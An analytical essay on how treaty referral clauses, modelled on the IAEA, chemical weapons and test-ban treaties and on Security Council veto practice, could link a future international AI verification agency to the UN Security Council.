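# Referral clauses linking an international AI agency to the UN Security Council

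## What a referral clause is and what the Security Council can do with it

A referral clause is a treaty provision for referring a suspected or established violation to the United Nations Security Council. Several arms control treaties contain one, including the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and the treaty banning nuclear tests. The oldest of these clauses is in the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to military use.

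Agencies of this kind are better at inspecting than at punishing. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, the IAEA may cut off assistance to an offender, call for the return of equipment and suspend the offender's membership rights. A government that has decided to build a bomb can tolerate these penalties. A referral clause is meant to bring the matter from the inspectors to the Security Council, which can order every UN member to stop trading with the offender and can authorise the use of force.

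An international AI agency would verify whether states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. No such agency exists, so anyone drafting a referral clause for one will have to borrow from treaties on other subjects.

### How the Council votes

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter (*Chapter V*) gives each member one vote. A procedural decision, meaning one about how the Council conducts its own business, needs votes from any nine members. Any other decision is "substantive" and also needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. Article 27 also requires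 a party to a dispute to abstain from some of these votes, but the Council has mostly ignored this duty.

The Council has long treated a permanent member's abstention as no obstacle to a resolution, although the phrase, read literally, seems to require a "yes" from all five. The International Court of Justice accepted the Council's reading in 1971. A permanent member must therefore vote "no" to block a resolution. *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), a statistical note from the UK government, does not count a permanent member's "no" as a veto if the draft lacked the required votes anyway. A resolution against a treaty violator can thus fail without a veto if seven of the fifteen members decline to support it.

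Without the veto, there would have been no United Nations. Smaller states fought it at the San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the Charter. The great powers replied that they could not be expected to take on the duty of keeping the peace on the basis of decisions they had opposed. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts how Tom Connally, a US senator, told the delegates that if they went home and reported that they had defeated the veto, they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. By the end of 2025 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, including 155 by the Soviet Union and later Russia and 94 by the United States. Abolishing the veto would take a Charter amendment, which needs approval by two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members,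 including all five permanent ones. Security Council Report thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, which understates the difficulty.

A permanent member can veto the Council's decisions on substantive matters but not on procedural ones. The Council has always treated adopting the agenda for a meeting as procedural, according to *Eight points on ‘preliminary question’ or ‘double veto’* (Sievers and Daws, 2020). So a permanent member cannot, on its own, prevent the Council from discussing an agency's report, but it can prevent an investigation. The four governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference claimed the veto over any decision to investigate in their joint statement on voting, which the United Nations reprints in its repertory of Charter practice. They argued that an investigation may start a chain of events that ends in enforcement.

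Members may also disagree about whether a draft is procedural or substantive. Lawyers call this the "preliminary question", and the Council can settle it by a vote. That vote is itself substantive, so a permanent member can veto it. Suppose nine members present a draft as procedural. A permanent member can vote against treating it as procedural, which makes it substantive, and then vote against the draft itself. This is the "double veto", a name Sievers and Daws consider partly a misnomer. It has largely fallen out of use, because on every resolution since 1959 the members have tacitly agreed on which kind of question they were voting on. It still matters to treaty drafters, because a clause that labelled the Council's handling of a violation "procedural" would not settle the question in the Council.

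### What the Charter allows, and what a treaty cannot add

Article 34 of the Charter belongs to Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. It allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to friction between states, to determine whether its continuation is likely to endanger peace. The Council does not have to establish a threat before it investigates.

The Council takes binding measures under Chapter VII. It must first determine, under Article 39, whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it finds one, it can impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as embargoes, cuts in transport and communications, and the breaking of diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 allows military action by air, sea or land. The Council has no army of its own, so in practice it authorises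 willing states to act.

None of these articles mentions arms control treaties. The Council has no standing mandate to police them, so when it takes up a violation it has to fit the case under one of its general powers. The central legal limit on referral clauses is that a treaty can send a matter to the Council but cannot oblige it to act, because the Council's powers come from the Charter alone. A treaty on chemical weapons or AI binds only the states that join it and the agency they set up, and some Council members may not have joined.

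A breach of the treaty is therefore not automatically a threat to the peace. An agency may establish that a state hid a laboratory or filed false declarations, and the Council may still decide that the same evidence does not justify action under Chapter VII. The Council has little guidance for making that decision about AI, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) observes that the meaning of Article 39 in that field remains underdeveloped. The Council can also act without a breach or a referral, for example against a weapons programme in a state that never signed the treaty.

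The permanent members could promise in the treaty itself not to use the veto, and breaking that promise would breach the treaty. But the veto would almost certainly still count in the Council, because Article 27 of the UN Charter would be unchanged.

The drafters can control how a matter reaches the Council. They can specify who must report, on what finding, with what evidence and how quickly. They can also oblige the parties to cooperate with whatever the Council decides.

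### The Baruch Plan

The United States once sought much stronger enforcement. In January 1946 the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls on atomic weapons. That March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own or operate all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the Commission, adopted the idea and added penalties. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed five offences for which the treaty should fix punishments in advance, including possession of a bomb, seizure of one of the authority's plants and wilful interference with its work. He then addressed the veto power in the UN Charter, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

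Baruch argued that a Council that needed unanimity would act too slowly. He estimated that another country might, at the time, need several years to produce a bomb from scratch. Once the authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted to remove the veto only in matters of atomic energy.

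Delegates applauded in public, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer on 19 June, which reversed the American order. A convention would first ban nuclear weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months, and only then would a system of control be set up.

On 30 December, the Commission nevertheless adopted a report containing the veto ban, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko said lifting the unanimity rule from sanctions would undermine the Council and contradict the Charter. Gromyko did not object to majority voting inside the control agency, which would carry out daily inspections. Kihss described the dispute over sanctions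 as the only major point on which the delegations still differed.

Later evidence casts doubt on that account's suggestion that the veto clause sank the plan. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, points out that Stalin had launched his own bomb programme within days of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He had no intention of letting the Americans keep their weapons while an agency took shape that the West would probably lead. Fischer adds that Stalin, like the rulers of many other countries, would not have accepted the transfer of so much power to an international body. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

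Baruch's plan would probably have failed even without the clause suspending the veto, but the clause would still be hard to revive because of the obstacle it faced. The Soviet Union had insisted from the start that the UN Atomic Energy Commission work under the direction of the Security Council, subject to the veto, and the United States and Britain had accepted. A proposal to suspend the veto therefore had to pass through a body where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Commission ended its work in 1949 after some 200 sessions.

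### The settlement of 1956

President Eisenhower returned to the subject in December 1953, proposing a more modest agency that would promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and guard against diversion to weapons. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a 1956 draft, records the exchanges that followed. In March 1954 the United States suggested that the agency report to the Security Council and the General Assembly when either asked. In a September 1954 note, the Soviet Union went further and said the Council should consider any question touching the security of member states. In November it complained that the United States was now backing an agency that would not answer to the Council.

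The Americans had their own reasons to accept the link. Bechhoefer, who had served on the American side of the talks, considered a direct relationship with the Council obviously necessary because the agency's work was so close to disarmament and international security (*Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1959).

Twelve states drafted the Statute in early 1956. On a Soviet proposal, they included a duty to notify the Security Council whenever the agency's work raised questions within the Council's competence, which became Article III.B.4. Fischer notes that this duty would let the Soviet Union use its veto when its interests required it, "precisely what the Baruch plan had sought to avoid". Under Article XII.C, the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that takes the agency's political decisions, must report noncompliance to all members, the Security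 Council and the General Assembly.

The reporting duty was already in the Commission's report of December 1946, which had the control authority report serious violations to the treaty's parties, the General Assembly and the Security Council, the same three addressees as in Article XII.C. The drafters of 1956 kept this duty from the American plan but dropped the provision that no permanent member could veto punishment. In exchange, they got an agency that both the United States and the Soviet Union would join. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that eighty-two states took part in the conference that approved the agency's statute, and that seventy signed it on 26 October 1956.

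### The parts of a referral

Later treaties vary the 1956 arrangement, but a referral always has the same four parts. The first is the trigger, the fact or decision that permits or requires a referral under the treaty. The second is the decision to refer. A governing board may make it by voting on a formal finding of noncompliance, or a single government may act on its own accusation, as Russia did in October 2022 under the Biological Weapons Convention. The third is transmission, the route by which the report and any accompanying evidence reach the Council. The fourth is the Council's response, which may be to do nothing. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* divides the IAEA's procedure into smaller steps, starting with the inspectors' report to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff, and notes that the last three of those steps can happen one after another or all at once.

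In Iran's case, the trigger and the transmission to the Council were some fifteen months apart. The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, but reporting that breach to the Council took a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune (2026) explains, and the Board did not adopt it until September 2026, after a war. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026), with Russia, China and Niger against. The Board asked the Director General to report the new resolution and the earlier ones to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Russia and China could not stop the resolution because the Board decides such questions by a majority of those voting, but either can veto a substantive resolution in the Council.

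## Referral by a governing board: the nuclear agency's procedure

Apart from its timing, the procedure in Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute looks automatic. Inspectors who discover noncompliance "shall report" it to the Director General, who must pass their report on to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and it must report the noncompliance to the Security Council. The Statute sets no deadline for the report to the Council, so the Board could let fifteen months pass between its finding against Iran and its report.

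Under Article XII.C, the Board may cut off assistance only if the offending state has failed to correct its breach "within a reasonable time". The Board's duty to report a breach has no such condition, so on the plain text it should report even a state that has already corrected it.

The Board's thirty-five member governments can report noncompliance without the approval of the agency's full membership. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, approves the other reports the agency must submit to the United Nations and can send them back, but Article V exempts reports of noncompliance. The Conference elects twenty-two of the Board's members, and the outgoing Board designates the rest from the states most advanced in nuclear technology. In practice, this keeps all five permanent members of the Security Council on the Board.

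### Three grounds for a report

Article XII.C is older than the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. The standard terms are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), generally known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 19 lets the Board report to the Council without finding a breach. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that all nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it "may make the reports" described in Article XII.C. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have given and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

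Under Article III.B.4, the agency must notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. This notification goes only to the Council, whereas reports under Article XII.C and paragraph 19 also go to the General Assembly and the agency's members.

Under Article XII.C, the Board judges whether a state has breached its agreement. A government that forgets to declare a few grams of uranium has done so, though the inspectors may be able to account for all of it and the Council would have no reason to be concerned. Under paragraph 19, the Board judges whether the inspectors can verify the state's nuclear material. An older IAEA guide applies the paragraph where "technical or other circumstances" have prevented verification, so the state need not be at fault. For example, inspectors cannot verify a store of enriched uranium that an earthquake has buried. Under Article III.B.4,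 the Board judges whether the matter affects international peace. An air raid on an inspected reactor might well concern the Council even if the state that owns the reactor has not breached its agreement.

### How "shall" became discretion

The Board must report any noncompliance it finds, but no provision requires it to make such a finding. Neither the Statute nor INFCIRC/153 defines noncompliance, and INFCIRC/153 does not use the word. A majority that does not want to report a case to the Security Council can decline to find noncompliance.

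The agency's safeguards department screens violations before the Board sees them. It detects many more than it reports individually, and most appear only in an annual summary, if at all. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, reconstructs the department's criteria in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. By his account, the department has reported a violation individually when it made the safeguards agreement impracticable to apply, when it suggested that diversion had occurred or may have occurred, or when there was some sign of weapons intent.

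In 2003 the choice of whether to use the word "non-compliance" became a way of controlling referral. Inspectors had established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes how the Bush administration pressed the agency's staff to call this "non-compliance", expecting the word to trigger the duty to report. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked the agency's lawyers, who concluded that he had discretion over whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, and over whether to use the term. They also concluded that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing.

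In his report of 10 November 2003, ElBaradei accordingly wrote of Iran's "breaches of its obligation to comply", and the Board adopted the phrase. This choice is hard to reconcile with the legal advice. If "breach" and "noncompliance" are equivalent, avoiding the second word should have changed nothing, but in practice it gave the Board room not to act. According to Findlay, the staff had not used "noncompliance" again in any later case as of 2016.

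The Board has loosened the duty in two further ways. It reported Romania and Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", which the Council understood as a hint to do nothing. In 2005, it also made a finding against Iran without promptly reporting it to the Council. Jenkins notes that in every earlier referral, the report had followed the finding within days.

John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that the "may" in paragraph 19 does not permit all this, though it appears to. In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) relies on a history of the negotiations that American participants compiled in 1984 and participants from other countries checked. The negotiators expected that the agency would rarely be able to prove diversion, so they used "may" to extend the Board's powers to reporting on strong suspicion. On this view, the Board must report noncompliance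 once it has found it.

Carlson's history of what the negotiators intended is persuasive, but the Board has departed from that intent in practice, and nobody has made it change. A drafter who wants an automatic report would have to tie it to a fact that no committee votes on, such as a refused inspection, and set a deadline for the report.

### The cases that reached the Council, and two that did not

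The Board has reported six states to the Security Council, one of them twice. It declined to make a finding against two others, South Korea and Egypt, although the inspectors had documented serious breaches.

| State | Year | What was at issue | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret enrichment work that came to light after the Gulf War | Found noncompliance and reported it |
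| Romania | 1992 | A plutonium experiment under the Ceaușescu regime | Reported it for information only |
| North Korea | 1993 | Doubts about its plutonium declaration, and a refused special inspection | Found noncompliance and reported it |
| Libya | 2004 | A weapons programme that Libya had just renounced | Found noncompliance and reported it for information only |
| South Korea | 2004 | Undeclared experiments that produced small amounts of fissile material | Made no finding |
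| Egypt | 2005 | Comparable undeclared experiments | Made no finding |
| Iran | 2005–2006 | Years of undeclared work and concealment | Found noncompliance in 2005 and reported it in 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | A suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007 | Found noncompliance and reported it |
| Iran | 2025–2026 | Unexplained uranium at undeclared sites | Found noncompliance in 2025 and reported it in 2026 |

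South Korean scientists had breached the rules by using undeclared nuclear material over an extended period, and some officials had at first behaved in ways that could look like concealment. The Board nevertheless accepted the government's assurance that it had not known about its scientists' work. The experiments had stopped, and the inspectors had no evidence that the government meant to acquire the capacity to make nuclear weapons. Jenkins thinks the Board in essence decided that the case had no implications for peace and security. He concedes that a formal finding would have helped the system by setting the threshold low enough to catch doubtful cases.

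Carlson explains the leniency differently. He argues that when a state fails to declare material, the agency should presume that the failure may be part of a plan to divert it, and the state then has to show otherwise. South Korea and Egypt could point to poorly trained regulators who lacked independence and had a weak safeguards culture, but a state with an undeclared enrichment plant could not plausibly offer that excuse.

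Jenkins identifies several recurring features among the five states reported before Syria. The inspectors had found undeclared activities connected with producing fissile material, evidence of deliberate concealment, and grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make weapons. The Board did not demand proof of any of this, and in two of the five cases the state had not withheld cooperation. Jenkins compares these decisions to case law that a later Board can consult without being bound by a definition.

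The comparison with courts is too generous to the Board, because courts publish their reasons and the Board does not. Romania does not fit the pattern well. Findlay groups it with South Korea and Egypt as a case that a single report settled, but the Board referred only Romania to the Security Council. Referral did little harm to Romania's new government because the previous regime had committed the offence, whereas South Korea would have had to answer for experiments carried out by its current institutions.

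The Board can also lift a finding, though the Statute contains no procedure for doing so. On 9 September 2026, the day it reported Iran, the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in noncompliance, ending a finding that had stood for fifteen years. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's had helped the agency resolve every outstanding question. The inspectors confirmed that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor and located about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal.

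### Who should decide what noncompliance is

In 2009 the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, an independent panel, proposed that the agency apply technical criteria consistently in making its finding and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. The commission said that worry about those consequences had delayed the finding in Iran's case by nearly three years, which had put the agency's credibility at risk. It also complained that the agency was demanding more proof than its own agreements required, since under paragraph 19 an inability to verify is enough.

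Jenkins wrote his article to answer the commission. He points out that the Board made its finding in September 2005, less than two years after first considering it. More importantly, he thinks the Board was right to wait. In October 2003 Iran had offered European ministers a suspension of enrichment and wider inspections, and almost every Board member wanted to give that offer a chance. An automatic referral would have removed Iran's incentive to cooperate.

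He also considers a precise definition dangerous, because drafters cannot foresee every form of cheating and a majority could use a gap in the text as an excuse not to report something serious. He does not accept that "unable to verify" is a clear technical test, because it might mean that the state has obstructed the inspectors, or only that the inspectors lack sufficient grounds to rule out diversion.

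Carlson wants a shared understanding of "noncompliance" because he thinks inconsistency damages the system. He would treat it as a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and would ask whether diversion is more likely than not. This test is narrower than automatic referral of every fault, but the Board would still have to decide which provisions are essential and whether the evidence makes diversion likely.

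Jenkins makes the stronger case on definitions, but his defence of the Board's political role is weaker. He points out that the same governments instruct their delegates in Vienna and New York, and sees an advantage in letting them exercise political judgment twice. But a government that wants restraint can already argue for it in the Council, so a second opportunity in Vienna mostly helps governments that would rather the Council never received the case. Findlay mentions a related motive, which is that the Board may want to keep control of a matter rather than hand it to an unpredictable Council where any permanent member has a veto.

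Giving the decision to the Director General would not remove the politics. According to Jenkins, ElBaradei openly opposed a finding in the weeks before the vote of September 2005, and most likely would not have made one if the decision had been his. The staff already choose which violations to report separately and what to call them. Automatic referral is feasible for a few events that need little interpretation, such as a locked gate or a missed declaration. Anything that depends on a state's intentions requires judgment, and the treaty can only specify who makes that judgment and by when.

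### Iran, 2005 and 2006

The Board made its first finding against Iran on 24 September 2005, after Iran had resumed the enrichment-related work it had suspended. The resolution's text is in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005). The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. According to leaked accounts, Venezuela voted against, Russia and China abstained, and India voted in favour.

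In the first operative paragraph, the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted noncompliance "in the context of Article XII.C". It cited ElBaradei's report of November 2003 for the details, so the evidence was almost two years old, and the Board had already had it when it earlier chose the word "breaches". The change since then was in Iran's conduct in the negotiations. The resolution even acknowledged good progress in correcting the original breaches.

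In the second paragraph, which dealt with Article III.B.4, the Board found that Iran's history of concealment and the resulting lack of confidence in its peaceful purposes had "given rise to questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". The Board did not mention paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement. It then postponed the consequences by saying that it "will address the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C". The Board thereby accepted that a report was required but left the date open.

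ElBaradei defended this arrangement the same day. In the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran* (2005), he said that he had reported breaches and that the Board had to judge whether they amounted to noncompliance. He also called whether to tell the Security Council, and in what context, "clearly a policy judgement" for the Board. He was encouraged that the case had stayed with the agency in Vienna, which left time for negotiation until at least the November meeting.

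Iran objected to the lack of consensus. *Statement by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs on IAEA Resolution* (2005) treated the split vote as a sign of pressure from a few powers. But the Statute does not require consensus, and ElBaradei called the decision valid even though he regretted the division.

After the negotiations failed, the Board voted in February 2006 to refer the matter to the Security Council. The vote was 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour. The Board asked the Director General to tell the Council what steps the Board required of Iran, and to pass on all of the agency's reports and resolutions on the matter.

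### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The second case began with uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

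The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) this time used every available ground for referral. Paragraph 3 makes the finding under Article XII.C, based on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Paragraph 4 adds that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, which is the test in paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 5 finds that Grossi, the Director General, could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, and that this raised questions for the Council under Article III.B.4. A state contesting the referral would now have to rebut all three findings, and Iran's denial that any material had been diverted would not rebut the one about verification.

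The Board then postponed the report in almost the same words it had used in 2005. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

The Board did not make the report at its next four meetings. In November 2025 it demanded information about the enriched uranium and the bombed sites by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). In June 2026 it recalled the finding and again said it was ready to address the "timing and content" of a report. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records a vote of 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions. When the Board reported Iran that September, 23 members voted in favour. Findlay observed in 2016 that support for noncompliance findings was falling from case to case, and it had fallen to 17 votes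 by Syria's case in 2011. During the second Iranian case, support grew while the number of opponents stayed at three.

France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the September resolution. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), described reporting as a "mandatory obligation" which the Board had repeatedly deferred to give Iran time. The same governments had helped the Board defer it. Their position makes sense only if the Statute obliges the Board to report eventually but lets it choose when, and an obligation with no deadline is hard to distinguish from an option. They also argued that cooperation had not improved after more than a year of patience. The delay is poor evidence about whether patience works, because a war began the day after the finding.

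In the new resolution, GOV/2026/61, the Board told the Director General to send the Security Council the resolution itself, those of June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). It also told him to keep reporting before each quarterly meeting and to keep sending those reports to the Council. The resolution called on Iran to enter talks without preconditions but did not mention the attacks on Iranian facilities.

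Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, attacked the resolution on legal grounds before the vote, arguing in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Article XII.C requires "credible and verifiable evidence" of a breach and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material. Article XII.C contains no such standard of evidence. A state can also break its agreement without diverting anything, by withholding information it owes. The negotiators wrote paragraph 19 because they doubted that inspectors would ever detect diversion as it happened.

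Najafi also cited the Board's December 2015 decision to close its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research. Findlay pointed out at the time that the Board had not declared every question resolved. The 2025 finding concerned Iran's cooperation from 2019 onwards.

Najafi's more serious argument is that compliance was impossible. He said Iran could not give safe access to bombed sites under threat of further attack, and that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. This argument bears on the Board's complaint of June 2026, which was also sent to the UN in New York and concerned access after the bombing, but it does not excuse the failures between 2019 and June 2025.

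The sponsors replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no "technical or nuclear safety reason" prevented inspectors from entering. This addresses concerns about radiation or collapsed buildings, but not about air strikes. Paragraph 76(d) of INFCIRC/153 provides an alternative, though neither side seems to have wanted it. Under that paragraph, a state with safety grounds for limiting access to a site must promptly arrange other means of verification with the agency. According to Carlson, no state had used it as of 2022.

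In *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, the three governments called the June 2025 finding politically motivated, blamed it for opening the way to the attacks, and asserted that the "referral" lacked a legal basis. They did not support this assertion with a reading of Article XII.C. Their only developed legal argument concerned another agenda item, the agency's reporting under older Council resolutions. The three governments reject the return of those resolutions through snapback.

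Iran had few ways to test its objections before a court. INFCIRC/153 sends most disputes about a safeguards agreement to arbitration, but paragraph 22 excludes disputes over any finding under paragraph 19 and any action the Board takes based on such a finding. Article XVII of the Statute is wider and refers unsettled disputes about the Statute's meaning to the International Court of Justice, but it does not suspend a report while a case is pending.

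## Referral reserved for grave cases: the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

The IAEA Board has sometimes avoided its duty to report every breach by not making a finding. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, instead required referral only in serious cases and gave the treaty's agency milder measures for the rest. That agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has 193 members, which meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties. Between sessions, a governing board of forty-one members, the Executive Council, makes the decisions.

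### Four measures and a shortcut

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out increasingly severe measures. The Executive Council first asks the offending state to correct the problem by a set date. If the state misses the date, the Conference may, on the Executive Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges until it complies. Where a prohibited activity threatens "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the convention, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as a trade embargo, but it cannot oblige members to carry them out. Finally, "in cases of particular gravity", the Conference "shall" bring the issue to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council, with the relevant information and conclusions.

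The Conference need not take these measures in order. It can suspend a state's rights only after the state misses a deadline to correct a violation, but it could refer a gas attack without first giving the attacker time to comply.

The convention does not define "particular gravity", so a government that opposes a referral can accept that a breach occurred and argue that it is not grave enough. That is probably better for the inspectors, because governments can keep a case from the Security Council without disputing the inspectors' findings. Under such a rule, it would have been easy to treat South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments as a breach that needed correcting but not referring. But an undefined threshold also gives governments an excuse to oppose referral in serious cases.

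In cases of "particular gravity and urgency", paragraph 36 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* requires the Executive Council to take the matter "directly" to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and to tell all members that it has done so. The Executive Council refers these cases itself because the Conference may be months away from its next session, and members who call a special one may have to wait thirty days for it to open. The paragraph covers "doubts or concerns regarding compliance" as well as breaches, so the Executive Council needs no formal finding before it refers a case. It must consult the state involved but needs neither that state's consent nor the Conference's.

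The voting rule for this shortcut is stricter than the rule for the slower route through the Conference. The Executive Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes out of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA's 35-member Board reported Iran in September 2026 with 23 votes, which would have been one too few under this rule. The Conference needs two thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count against a motion, although the chairman must first defer the vote for 24 hours and seek consensus.

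### The test-ban treaty's open address

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty follows the chemical convention closely except in the final step, referral. Under Article V, the Conference of its members, "or alternatively, if the case is urgent, the Executive Council", may bring an issue to the attention of "the United Nations". The treaty uses "may" where the chemical convention uses "shall", omits the requirement of particular gravity, and does not specify which part of the United Nations should receive the referral.

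The reason for letting the Executive Council act is the same as in the chemical convention. According to an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, the negotiators feared long delays if every urgent case had to wait for a special meeting of the Conference. Suspected nuclear explosions would probably go to the Security Council, according to the same analysis, because they are serious and call for quick action, but the members could choose the General Assembly or both.

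Article IX of the test-ban treaty requires a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council, so Article V's looser reference to "the United Nations" is unlikely to be an oversight. The looser wording means that members must choose during a crisis which UN body to approach. A majority that expects a veto in the Security Council can send its evidence to the General Assembly, which has no veto but cannot impose sanctions. However, governments that have lost the argument over whether to refer a case can then dispute where to send it. The chemical weapons convention avoids this second dispute by naming both bodies, and gives up nothing of value by doing so.

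After an on-site inspection, the Executive Council must consider whether a breach has occurred and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so. If it concludes that further action may be necessary, it "shall take the appropriate measures in accordance with Article V", which makes referral optional.

| Provision | Who refers | In which cases | Duty or option | Addressee |
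|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article XII.C | Board of Governors | Any noncompliance it finds | "Shall" | All members, Security Council, General Assembly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Conference | "Particular gravity" | "Shall" | General Assembly, Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII | Executive Council | "Particular gravity and urgency" | "Shall" | General Assembly, Security Council |
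| Test-ban treaty, Article V | Conference, or Executive Council if urgent | No threshold of gravity | "May" | "The United Nations" |

Nobody has been able to use the test-ban treaty's referral clause because the treaty is not yet in force. It will enter into force only after all forty-four states listed in an annex have ratified it. In 2025 governments held their fourteenth conference on how to achieve this, according to *Selected Statements*, a list kept by the CTBTO, the treaty's provisional organisation in Vienna.

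### Syria and the promise of September 2013

The chemical convention has faced a much harder test in Syria. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and President Obama considered military strikes on Syria. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and Syria deposited its instrument of accession to the convention the same day.

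The Executive Council adopted a timetable on 27 September, and the Security Council endorsed it unanimously that evening in Resolution 2118. Both texts are in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). Syria had seven days to supplement its list of weapons and sites, until 1 November to destroy its production equipment, and until the middle of 2014 to eliminate everything. The Executive Council also committed itself to a rapid version of the paragraph 36 procedure. If the Director General reported delay or a lack of cooperation, the Executive Council would meet within twenty-four hours to consider referring Syria to the Security Council, though its members remained free to decide against a referral.

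The Security Council also prepared for a breach. In paragraph 1 it determined that any use of chemical weapons, anywhere, was a threat to international peace and security, which settled in advance the question it must answer under Article 39 of the Charter. In paragraph 13 it said it was ready to consider OPCW referrals promptly. In paragraph 21 it decided that if Syria did not comply, or if anyone used chemical weapons there, it would "impose measures under Chapter VII".

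Right after the vote, the two ministers who had negotiated the deal explained that paragraph differently. According to the UN Security Council's meeting record, *The situation in the Middle East* (2013), John Kerry said that in the event of non-compliance "the Council will impose measures under Chapter VII". Sergei Lavrov said that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and did not allow "any automatic use of coercive measures". He added that the Council's response would have to match the violation, which would have to be "100 per cent proved".

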